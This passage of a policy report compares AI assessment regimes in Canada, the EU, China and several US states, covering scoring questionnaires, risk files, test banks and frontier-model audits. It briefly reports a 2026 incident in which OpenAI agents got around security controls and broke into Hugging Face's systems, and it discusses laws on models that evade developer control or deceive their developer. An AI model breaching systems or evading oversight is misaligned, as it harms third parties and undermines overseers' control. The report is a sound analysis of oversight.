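The secretariat also tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring answer when they don't know which answer is correct. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it isn't sure about. But on risk questions, a department that never looked into a problem can get a lower risk score than one that looked and found it. Some questions, such as the one on biased training data, offer "unsure" as an answer and ask for an explanation, which at least records what the department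 doesn't know.

Scores are comparable only within one version of the questionnaire. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* lists a raw score of 27 under version 0.9.1 for a system that recalculates employment insurance claims, which put it on Level II and required peer review. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* lists a score of 30 under version 0.10.0 for a related system, but that system was on Level I and needed no peer review, most likely because the newer version had a higher maximum. The secretariat's team calls the questionnaire a work in progress, according to the World Privacy Forum (2024), so such shifts will probably continue.

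### Peer review

The peer reviewer first checks the department's answers and confirms the level. If the answers are wrong, the reviewer should stop until the department has dealt with the discrepancies. The reviewer then examines the data, fairness, privacy, security, model and monitoring plans, usually over one to three months. Reviewers need at least five years of relevant experience, though a department may accept a mix of education and experience instead.

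This outside check is limited. The department picks the reviewer and may pay them, although the Government of Canada lists payment as a possible conflict of interest that both sides must disclose and manage. The reviewer may assess the documents without rerunning the system. The report goes to the senior official responsible for the programme, who must consider it but can launch the system anyway. The department then publishes the report or a plain-language summary.

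In one case, the data science team at Global Affairs Canada, the foreign ministry, reviewed a model that helps decide who is eligible for a work permit. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *Peer Review of the International Experience Canada Work Permit Eligibility Model* describes validating the department's own impact assessment as part of the task. The reviewers were outside the department but worked for the same government. The peer review guide recommends choosing experts from outside the department and warns against departments reviewing each other's systems.

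The biggest gap is at Level I, where peer review isn't required. If a department wrongly scores its system at 24%, no peer reviewer checks the score. Journalists and advocacy groups might notice the error in the published assessment, but they don't have the supporting documents.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* proposed in 2024 that the responsible official sign a report confirming compliance and send it to the secretariat. A signature would make it harder for the official to claim ignorance later, but the department would still be confirming its own compliance.

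Canada's rules cover the new use of the benefits tool fairly well on paper, because the duty falls on the department using the system rather than the vendor. The department must update its assessment when the system's functionality or scope changes. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* also calls for a new assessment after significant modifications. But the new use could begin as a habit among caseworkers, with no project, budget or software update to prompt anyone to reopen the questionnaire. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a consultation draft, proposed that departments record complaints, unexpected effects and cases where staff overrule the system. Managers would most likely learn of the new use from these records.

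### Europe's risk file

The EU AI Act uses no points. Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to run a risk management process throughout the system's life. The provider must:

1. identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system as intended
2. estimate how serious those risks are, both in intended use and in reasonably foreseeable misuse
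3. add any risks that appear in data collected after the sale
4. take measures against them.

The act also sets an order for the measures. The provider first removes or reduces risks through the system's design, as far as is technically feasible. It then adds controls for the risks it can't remove, and gives deployers the information and training they need to handle the remaining risks. It must test the system against metrics and thresholds chosen beforehand, and consider whether the system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable people.

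The provider then judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The act doesn't define "acceptable" or supply a scale. The vendor of the benefits tool might decide that the tool must find 98% of missing documents and do equally well on handwritten and typed forms. Another vendor might accept 90% and never compare results for the two kinds of form. Either vendor could satisfy Article 9 if it could defend its choice.

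The technical documentation records all this. The provider must write it before selling the system, keep it up to date and store it for ten years after the sale. It describes:

- the system's purpose, design and training data
- the human oversight it needs
- its accuracy, limits and foreseeable side effects
- the tests, with signed and dated reports
- the risk management process
- the changes the provider has made over time.

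Small firms may use a simplified form. The 2026 amendment extended this option to small mid-caps, which are somewhat larger companies (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026).

### The fundamental rights impact assessment

The provider can't know everywhere its system will be used, so Article 27 requires some deployers to do their own assessment. This requirement applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. It doesn't cover systems used in critical infrastructure or most private employers, so a company that screens job applicants with AI usually doesn't need an assessment.

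Before first using a high-risk system, the deployer must describe how, how often and for how long it will use the system, which groups of people the system could affect and what specific harm they could suffer. It must also describe who will oversee the system and what the deployer will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. The deployer sends the results to the national authority on a standard form and updates the assessment when any of these facts change.

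The authority does not have to approve the assessment before the deployer starts. The act sets no limit on how much harm to rights is acceptable. A benefits office could write that its system may wrongly suspend 500 people a year, describe a complaints process and go ahead. Its assessment would be complete, though the office might later lose in court under other laws.

### Who checks the file

For most stand-alone high-risk systems, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. It checks its own quality management system, compares the technical documentation with the act's requirements, and verifies that its design process and monitoring match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark (the EU's sign that a product meets its rules) and enters the system in an EU database.

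| Type of high-risk system | Who does the conformity assessment |
|---|---|
| Employment, education, credit, public benefits, critical infrastructure, policing, migration and courts | The provider |
| Biometrics, such as face recognition, if the provider fully applied harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
| Biometrics, in other cases | A notified body |
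| AI in products such as medical devices, lifts and toys | Whoever the product's own safety law requires, often a notified body |

When police, immigration or asylum authorities will use a biometric system that needs an outside check, a public supervisory authority does the check instead of a notified body. AI in machinery was previously in the last row. The 2026 amendment exempted it from most of the act, and the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas.

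A notified body reads the technical documentation, can demand more evidence or run its own tests, and issues a certificate only if the system passes. In the self-assessment route, no outsider has to read the documentation before the system is sold, though a national authority may ask for it later. A provider that breaches its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small firms, whichever is lower). The amendment also empowered the Commission's AI Office to demand information, inspect premises and impose fines. The office alone supervises many systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model.

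Providers can also decide that a system in a listed field isn't high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. According to the law firm Cooley (2026), the Commission wanted to drop the requirement to register such systems, but Parliament and the member states refused. The register gives authorities a list of companies that have exempted their systems, but the provider still makes the decision alone.

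### The 2026 timetable and the missing standards

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the July 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Existing systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. The original act already set that date, although Cooley lists it among the extensions.

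The main reason for the delay was that the harmonised standards were not ready. These are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has published a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that providers who follow the standard comply with the part of the act it covers. Without such standards, each provider has to work out for itself what phrases like "appropriate measures" mean in practice. The Commission originally asked for the standards by April 2025. The first draft to go out for public comment was the one on quality management, in October 2025. In July 2026 Cooley still expected standards and guidance to develop further before the new deadlines.

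The Commission had proposed that the duties apply six or twelve months after it confirmed that the standards and other tools were available, with a final deadline in case they never were. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead, so companies can plan and the standards bodies can't postpone the law by missing another deadline. But the duties will apply in December 2027 even if the standards are still missing. In that case every provider of a biometric system would need a notified body, because the option to self-assess depends on the standards.

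The deadlines also exempt many older systems. A provider that lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant date may keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. This gives companies a reason to launch before December 2027 and then avoid significant design changes, even those that would make the system safer.

### The new use under European law

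The vendor of the benefits tool could argue that listing missing documents is a narrow procedural task. It would then register the tool as not high-risk and need no risk file. Using the tool to suspend benefits, however, is clearly high-risk. Under Article 25, an organisation that changes a system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The benefits office would therefore have to write the risk file, carry out the conformity assessment and sign the declaration, as well as assess the effect on fundamental rights.

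That puts the duty on the organisation that created the danger, but the office didn't build the tool and may not know how the vendor trained it. The vendor normally has to supply information and access, but it can avoid handing over its documentation by clearly stating at the time of sale that customers must not turn the tool into a high-risk system. Any careful vendor will put that in the contract. The office would then be unable to write an honest risk file and should stop using the tool to flag fraud. That would protect claimants, but only if someone there realises that the office has become a provider.

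The result would have been different if the vendor had treated the tool as high-risk from the start. It would then have had to consider foreseeable misuse, and it could easily have foreseen that an office might read meaning into missing paperwork. The vendor could have warned against this in the instructions, which deployers must follow, or designed the tool so that staff couldn't sort claimants by the number of missing documents.

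### China's question banks and pass marks

China's assessment mostly tests a model's data and outputs. *Cybersecurity Technology* (GB/T 45654-2025), a standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, took effect in November 2025. It is aimed mainly at public generative AI services that could shape opinion or mobilise people. The standard lists 31 risks in five categories. The provider must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions that covers every risk, and update it at least monthly.

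| Category | Number of risks | Examples | Minimum questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography, harmful falsehoods | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation, health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, disclosure of trade secrets | 20 |
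| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, breach of privacy, harm to health | 20 |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers in medicine or finance | 20 |

"Safety" here includes political censorship. A model that gave accurate answers about a banned political movement could fail in the first category.

Two more banks, each with at least 500 questions, test when the model refuses to answer. One contains questions it should refuse, and the other contains questions it should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups, gender and health, so a provider can't pass by making its model refuse everything sensitive.

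| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data of each type | 98% acceptable |
| Answers, checked by people | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Answers, checked by software | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions to refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
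| Questions to answer | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |

The provider must also sample each source of training data before and after collecting it, and drop the source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or "unhealthy". Other checks cover documents and procedures, such as consent for personal data, training for data labelers, and complaint channels.

The letters "GB/T" mark a recommended standard, not a compulsory one. The 90% pass mark for answers is in the main text, while the sample sizes and the pass marks for refusals are in an appendix "for reference". Providers still have a strong reason to follow the standard, because it is meant to support the filing that regulators require. In an editor's note to the English translation, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are when Chinese companies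 compete so hard and update their models so fast. Some of the companies tested under the standard helped to draft it, including Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek.

### What the pass marks miss

The overall pass mark can hide a failure on one type of discrimination. If a provider's bank has 2,000 questions and the minimum 50 on gender, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about 25 gender questions. A model that gave a sexist answer to all 25 and an acceptable answer to everything else would score 97.5% and pass easily. If the bank had the minimum of 50 questions for each of the nine types of discrimination, the sample would contain about 225 discrimination questions, and the model could fail 100 of them and still pass. A separate pass mark for each category would prevent this and require few extra questions.

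The test also checks single answers for discriminatory content and doesn't compare groups. If a chatbot advised a woman to ask for a salary of 200,000 yuan and a man with the same experience to ask for 230,000, a checker would accept both answers, because neither contains anything discriminatory. The bias appears only when someone compares the two. New York's audits and India's fairness standard do compare groups, using selection rates.

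Finally, each provider writes its own questions. The standard sets their number and subjects but not their difficulty, so providers' scores aren't comparable even though the same pass mark applies to all of them. A company that asks mild questions could score 99%, while one with a safer product could score 91% because it asks harder questions.

### Filing with the regulator

The filing reduces this problem because officials can ask their own questions. Under the binding rules of 2023, the provider of a service that is open to the public and could sway opinion submits its security assessment to the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The supporting documents include the provider's test questions and its list of blocked keywords. Officials review them and may test the model before the filing goes to the national office. The regulator said 302 services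 had completed the process by the end of 2024. Companies that build an app on an already filed model usually need only a simpler registration.

This system would probably miss the new use of the benefits tool. A list of missing documents contains none of the 31 risks, whether a clerk uses it to send a reminder or to stop a payment. The standard requires the provider to justify each field in which it offers its service and to add protections for important uses such as "social governance" and medical information, but this applies only to uses the provider declares, so it would not cover one that a customer invents later. The provider must also repeat its internal assessment after an important update to the model, but nobody has updated this one. The 2023 rules exclude tools that an organisation uses only internally, without offering them to the public, so the office might have no duty under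 them.

### Numbers or judgement

Numbers have advantages. A department in Ottawa can see within a day roughly how much scrutiny its system will face, and a Chinese provider knows what result it needs. A fixed pass mark is also harder to dispute than a phrase like "acceptable risk", so it helps an official who has to tell a powerful company that it failed.

The numbers also depend on people's judgement. In Canada's questionnaire, officials rate the effect on people's rights as little, moderate, high or very high, and two honest teams could disagree. In China, the provider uses judgement to write the questions, and a person uses it to decide whether an answer is acceptable. Adding scores into a total also treats different things as interchangeable, so good data can offset a severe effect on people's income. The European approach avoids this problem because a provider can decide that one serious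 risk outweighs everything else, but a provider under pressure to sell can also decide that the same risk is acceptable.

Scores are therefore better for deciding how closely to look at a system than for proving that it is safe. An error in that decision does less harm if some features override the total score. Canada could, for instance, place any system that can stop a person's income at Level III, whatever the other answers on the questionnaire. Europe already classifies systems as high-risk by their use, without adding up a score. Its weakness is that most providers then do their own conformity assessment without a common benchmark. The harmonised standards would help if they set measurable limits for particular uses. If they only describe procedures, two providers could follow the same standard and still reach opposite conclusions about the same risk.

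### Self-assessment or an outside check

The best argument for self-assessment is that the people who build a system know it best and can fix problems early, when fixes cost less. Outside reviewers take months and may be scarce. If every high-risk system in Europe needed review by a notified body, companies could wait a long time, and small ones would suffer most. The counterargument is that an organisation that wants to launch a system also controls what goes into its assessment, such as the answers in Canada, the thresholds in Europe or the test questions in China.

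An outside check is much more useful if the checker can change those inputs rather than only confirm that the paperwork is complete. A Canadian peer reviewer can challenge the department's answers, a European notified body can demand more tests, and Chinese officials can ask the model new questions.

Publishing assessments is a cheaper safeguard. Canada does this, so an advocate for disabled people can read that a department expects only "moderate" harm and dispute it. Most of a European risk file stays confidential, and the public database contains only basic information about each system. Companies have good reason to keep their source code and security measures private, but that doesn't justify hiding their lists of foreseeable harms.

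A reasonable compromise is to let organisations assess most systems themselves and have outsiders check a random sample, including systems their owners rated low-risk. If outsiders checked 5% of systems each year, a department or company could not count on an understated risk going unnoticed, and this would cost a fraction of what checking every system would.

No check before launch would catch the problem at the benefits office, because the office changed its practice afterwards. The vendor may never hear about the change, and an outside reviewer who came a year earlier would have seen a harmless tool. The caseworkers know about it, and so do the claimants whose payments stopped. The duty to reassess therefore has to fall on the organisation that uses the system, as in Canada and part of European law. Inspectors also need to look at what staff do with the output, as well as at the software.

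## Audits of the companies that build the most powerful models

Most European providers judge for themselves whether the remaining risk of their systems is acceptable. The companies that build the most powerful models also write their own rules for handling dangerous models, and for years the law didn't require anyone outside these companies to check whether they followed them. The Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act will require a yearly outside audit from January 2028. The auditor must determine whether the company follows its rules, but doesn't have to judge whether the rules are adequate.

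### Which companies and dangers the Illinois law covers

A company needs an audit if it meets two thresholds. It must have trained, or started to train, a frontier model, which the Illinois General Assembly defines as a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) to train, including later fine-tuning. The company and its affiliates must also have had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A company that meets only the computing threshold has lighter duties, such as publishing basic facts about each new model and reporting serious incidents.

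Revenue is a poor measure of danger, because a new lab with billions of dollars from investors but no product yet could train one of the world's most powerful models without needing an audit.

The act deals only with catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of these things:

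- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that people could easily find elsewhere. It also excludes most of the harms that bias audits and risk assessments cover. A chatbot whose bad medical advice injured 1,000 patients one at a time would not count, and neither would a hiring model that discriminated against a million applicants.

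The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed that May, has the same audit clause as the enacted law, but it also specifies when a company that modifies another company's model counts as a frontier developer. The enacted law leaves this out, so there is some doubt about whether a large company that lightly fine-tunes another firm's frontier model would count, because the computing total includes the original training run.

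### What the company must write down

The main document is the frontier AI framework, in which the developer describes how it approaches ten subjects. The act does not prescribe the approach. The right-hand column below shows how an imaginary developer would answer if it wanted to promise as little as possible.

| Subject the framework must address | A weak answer |
|---|---|
| Use of national, international and industry standards | "We read published standards and adopt those we find suitable." |
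| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | "A model is dangerous if it lets someone with no scientific training build a biological weapon unaided." |
| Measures to reduce the risk | "If a model crosses the threshold, we forbid weapons work in the terms of use." |
| Review before release or extensive internal use | "The head of product reads a one-page summary." |
| Use of third parties to assess risks and safeguards | "We hire outside testers when we think it useful." |
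| Updates to the framework | "We review it every January." |
| Security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) | "Staff need a password and a code from their phone." |
| Response to critical safety incidents | "Staff email a shared mailbox, which a manager reads daily." |
| Internal governance | "One manager is responsible for this framework." |
| Risks from the company's own use of its models, including models that get around oversight | "We ask staff to report odd behaviour." |

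The developer must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and of how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state's emergency management agency a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use, normally every three months. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework, although honest and reasonable mistakes are not violations.

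The requirements to have a framework and to undergo audits both start in January 2028. The largest developers already have a framework because California has required one since January 2026.

### The audit and its report

The auditor checks the company's compliance and does not have to test a model, though some descriptions of the law suggest that outsiders will examine the models. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*, for example, mentions "independent inspections of AI systems".

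The audit is also limited to compliance with Section 10, which contains the framework and the duties described above. Levi and colleagues describe it as covering the act's obligations, but the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents and the protections for whistleblowers are in other sections. An auditor could therefore find a company compliant even if it failed to report an incident, unless the failure also broke a promise in the framework.

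The act requires the auditor to be competent and to have no financial interest in the developer, and gives it access to the materials it reasonably needs. The auditor's report must contain:

- whether the developer has substantially complied with Section 10
- any material deviations, the explanation for each, and recommendations for improving compliance
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the developer has appointed senior staff to carry out its duties and given them enough power
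- the names of the people who worked on the audit
- the auditor's procedures for managing conflicts of interest, and any conflicts those people had
- the method of the audit and the kind of information reviewed
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

The act does not define "substantially" or "material", so until auditors agree on how to apply these terms, two companies with the same record could get different reports. Suppose a developer's framework requires eight tests before each release, and the developer runs seven on time and the eighth a week after the release. One auditor might treat this as a minor delay, while another might call it a material deviation because the last test came too late to prevent the release.

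Auditors have the most freedom when they assess internal controls. An auditor could report that the person in charge of safety has no power to delay a launch, even if the framework never promised that power. The company's directors may find this more useful than anything else in the report.

Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the agency and the attorney general. The act requires the developer to hire an auditor every year but sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so a company that hired one in December 2028 might not publish anything until well into 2029.

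The developer makes the redactions itself and may remove whatever it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It has to describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the protected information. Neither the auditor nor anyone else has to approve the redactions. State officials may ask for access to the report, but the act entitles them only to a redacted version. It does exempt unredacted reports in the state's possession from public records requests, so the drafters evidently expected officials to obtain some, perhaps during an investigation.

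Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. A developer can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one if it skips the audit, fails to publish a required document, makes a false statement, fails to report an incident or doesn't follow its own framework. A bad audit report is not itself a violation, but a report that lists broken commitments gives the attorney general most of the evidence needed for a case. The fines are small relative to these companies' revenue. For a first violation, a developer just over the revenue threshold would lose at most 0.2% of a year's revenue, and one with revenue of $20 billion would lose at most 0.005%.

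### A weak framework, perfectly followed

Suppose the imaginary developer does everything it promised. Its new model can't guide a complete novice through building a biological weapon, but it gives a biology graduate detailed help with the steps that usually go wrong. The auditor finds the record of the novice test, the one-page summary initialed by the head of product, and the login settings. Staff emailed the shared mailbox four times, and the manager read each message the same day. The auditor correctly reports that the developer has substantially complied.

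A rival promises 12 tests by outside biologists and a 30-day wait before each release, but it runs 11 tests and waits 25 days before releasing a model with much better safeguards. Its report may have to list both shortfalls as material deviations, and the attorney general could sue. Anyone who compared only the two companies' results would choose the one with weaker safeguards.

**Compliance** means the company does what its framework promises. **Adequacy** means the promised measures, if the company carries them out, keep the risk acceptably low. The Illinois audit measures compliance, and even the auditor's recommendations concern how to comply better rather than how to make the models safer.

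A developer can also change its commitments to match what it does. Suppose its framework requires an outside biosecurity test before release, but the testers are running late. The company could delete that requirement, release the model the next day, and publish the new framework with a justification four weeks later. The auditor would see the change but might have no violation to report.

The act limits such behaviour a little. A company that called the weak framework "rigorous" might be making a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. Publication also lets outsiders compare frameworks, and the developer with the novice test would have to defend it to journalists, customers and its own researchers. But outsiders can only criticise the framework, and because the act penalises companies for breaking their promises, every company has a reason to promise less.

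There is still a good case for auditing compliance first. An auditor can check whether a company ran a test without deciding how much help with biology is too much, which experts disagree about. If auditors had to judge adequacy without an accepted standard, each would apply its own, and a company could choose the most lenient auditor. Compliance also matters however the dispute about adequacy is resolved, because even an excellent framework protects nobody if staff ignore it. A compliance audit is worth having as long as nobody takes a pass to mean that the company's models are safe.

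### California and New York: disclosure without an audit

The Illinois law is the third to follow a template that began with California's SB 53 and continued with New York's RAISE Act (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). DLA Piper (2026) calls the three laws very similar except for the audit.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
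| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit duties January 2028 |
| Published framework | Required | Required | Required |
| Usual deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | None | None | Yearly |

In California and New York, the attorney general can still act if a company breaks its framework. But without an audit, a whistleblower or a journalist will usually have to discover the violation first.

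California came close to requiring audits twice. SB 1047, a 2024 bill by Senator Scott Wiener, set out safety duties for developers of the largest models. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed amendments that included third-party audits from 2028, according to its *SB 1047*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He then convened experts to write a policy framework for such models, according to the committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

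Wiener's next bill, SB 53, began with protections for whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In July 2025 he added duties to publish safety protocols and a clause requiring yearly outside audits from 2030. The audit clause was no longer in the bill by September. The version that became law on 29 September, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) summarises, requires only frameworks and reports. The audit clause would have had the same weakness as the Illinois one, because auditors would have checked developers against their own protocols.

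New York gave up something different. As the legislature first passed it, the RAISE Act required reasonable safeguards and told companies not to release models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). That was a test of adequacy, though without an outside auditor to apply it. The amended act follows the California template instead. (Levi and colleagues give New York's threshold for catastrophic risk as 100 people, but that figure matches the original act.)

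The first year of SB 53 has shown a limit of relying on disclosure. In 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents got around security controls and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *The AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether this or any other incident of the past year met the threshold for reporting to the state. Much of what the public knows about these incidents comes from what companies chose to publish.

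Illinois would have the same problem. Its definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or harm from a realised catastrophic risk. The exception is when a model deceives its own developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. If an agent broke into another company's servers without hurting anyone, the incident might not meet that definition, and the yearly auditor has no duty to look for unreported incidents.

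### Outside tests under Europe's code of practice

European rules have outsiders examine the model itself rather than the company's compliance. The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to test them and reduce the risks. It presumes such risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. To show that they meet these duties, companies may sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

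Under that chapter, a company must have qualified, independent external evaluators test its model for systemic risks, in addition to its own tests. It may do without them in two situations:

- The model is similar to one that has already gone through the full process, and is at least as safe.
- The company searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and could not appoint any.

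In the second situation the company can still release the model, but it must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Illinois makes no exception for a developer that can't find an auditor. The European exception is sensible while evaluators are scarce, though a company that offered poor terms could get no applicants and then rely on the exception.

The company reports the results to the Commission's AI Office before it puts the model on the market. The report includes any available reports from external evaluators, or an explanation of why nobody outside the company tested the model.

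This is evaluation rather than a full audit because the outsiders don't examine whether the company keeps its promises. The code leaves that to the company, which must assess at least once a year whether its framework is adequate and whether it has followed the framework, and send the results to the AI Office. European officials therefore receive the company's own argument about whether its framework is adequate, which Illinois officials do not.

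The imaginary developer would have a harder time in Europe. It would have to explain to the AI Office why only help for complete novices counts as dangerous, and an external evaluator could discover that the model helps biology graduates. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, 3% is $600 million, or 600 times the maximum fine for a first violation in Illinois. However, the European rules don't require an outsider to visit the company and check whether the head of product reads the summary.

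### Proposals to judge adequacy

Several American proposals would have outsiders judge the framework or the risk itself, but none is law. California adopted a scheme for outside assessors in September 2026, but it is voluntary.

| Proposal | Who would check | What they would check | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Licensed IVOs, twice a year | Compliance and adequacy | Discussion draft from June 2026; nobody has formally introduced it |
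| FRONTIER Act | Independent auditors yearly; licensed IVOs for the very largest developers | Compliance; adequacy for the very largest | Introduced in the House in July 2026; not law |
| Dario Amodei's outline | Outside testers, and evaluators inside companies | Risks of models and training | Published November 2026; not a bill |
| California AB 1 | Evaluators inside companies, assigned by the state | Developers' handling of catastrophic risk | Introduced 7 December 2026 |

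Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft would require large frontier developers to retain an independent verification organization (IVO) licensed by the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Twice a year, and whenever the center's director asked, the IVO would check whether the developer complied with the law and whether its framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards were good enough to reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The IVO would send its reports to the director.

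An IVO could therefore tell the imaginary developer that its novice test was too narrow. The IVO would also have to decide what "acceptable" means, and two IVOs could decide differently. The draft handles this inconsistency better than Illinois could, because one federal office would see every report and could notice when an assessor was unusually lenient.

The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced on 23 July, grew out of that draft. Large developers' frameworks would have to meet minimum requirements, and the developers would undergo a yearly independent compliance audit, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). "Very large" developers would also face a separate "assessment". The bill's text, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines this as a licensed IVO's review of whether the framework and related policies are adequate.

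Setting minimum requirements is a cheaper way to fix weak frameworks than judging each one individually. If a rule required every developer to test whether a model helps people with a biology degree, an ordinary compliance audit would catch the imaginary developer. But fixed requirements go out of date, and a company can meet all of them and still miss a new danger. It makes sense for the bill to combine minimum requirements with individual judgement, because it adds the more expensive judgement only for the developers most likely to encounter such a danger first.

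Rep. Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor, argued that the bill rightly targets only a handful of companies (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). After the Hugging Face incident, Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic sponsor, pushed to add language on containing models to the bill and to hold a committee session in September (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). By mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). If the FRONTIER Act does not pass before the next Congress begins on 3 January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

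Anthropic's position has changed considerably. In July 2025 the company proposed a transparency framework under which large developers would publish their safety rules and certify their own compliance, with penalties for lying about it. It did not call for compulsory outside audits. In November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined much stronger legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, including compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. His proposal goes beyond auditing, because the government could also block risky training, and a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

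### Evaluators inside the building

California's AB 1, the ASSURE Act, would turn part of that idea into law. The state would assign "embedded evaluators" to developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development. This spending threshold would cover well-funded laboratories with no revenue, which the Illinois audit does not. Developers would have to assess catastrophic risk before using a model internally and before releasing it, and report critical safety incidents within 24 hours. The state's emergency services office could order a company to suspend a model's training, use or release, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

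Embedded evaluators are more like the resident inspectors whom the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at nuclear power plants than like auditors. A developer can train, use and replace a model between two yearly audits, so the Illinois auditor might learn of a dangerous experiment ten months after it ended, while an embedded evaluator could hear about it the same week. An embedded evaluator could also watch how the company uses its models internally, which outsiders otherwise know about only from the company's own summaries.

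Evaluators who share an office with the staff for years risk adopting the staff's point of view. The nuclear commission limits how long an inspector may stay at one plant partly for this reason. A yearly auditor keeps more distance and produces a signed report that outsiders can read, so embedded evaluators would work better alongside an audit than in place of one.

AB 1's supporters include the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and several researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind who spoke only for themselves. Mowshowitz (2026) endorses the bill in *RTFB*, assuming that its sponsors will fix some technical problems. A companion bill, SB 27, would make developers report each month how they divide their computing power between safety, research and customers. Independent verification of these reports would be unusual because it would examine a company's use of computers instead of its documents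 or models. The state could then limit the share of computing power that goes to research.

Critics often call such plans regulatory capture, meaning that large companies shape the rules to burden smaller rivals. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, used the term for Amodei's November outline, Axios reported. Mowshowitz replies that the California bills meaningfully restrict only the frontier companies and would leave them worse off. His reply answers the objection for small firms, which the thresholds exempt, but is less convincing for a new rival that has just begun to spend $100 million a year. That company would face many of the same duties as OpenAI with a fraction of its staff. Lawmakers could phase in the duties for such companies without weakening them for the leading ones.

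### Whether federal law should replace the state laws

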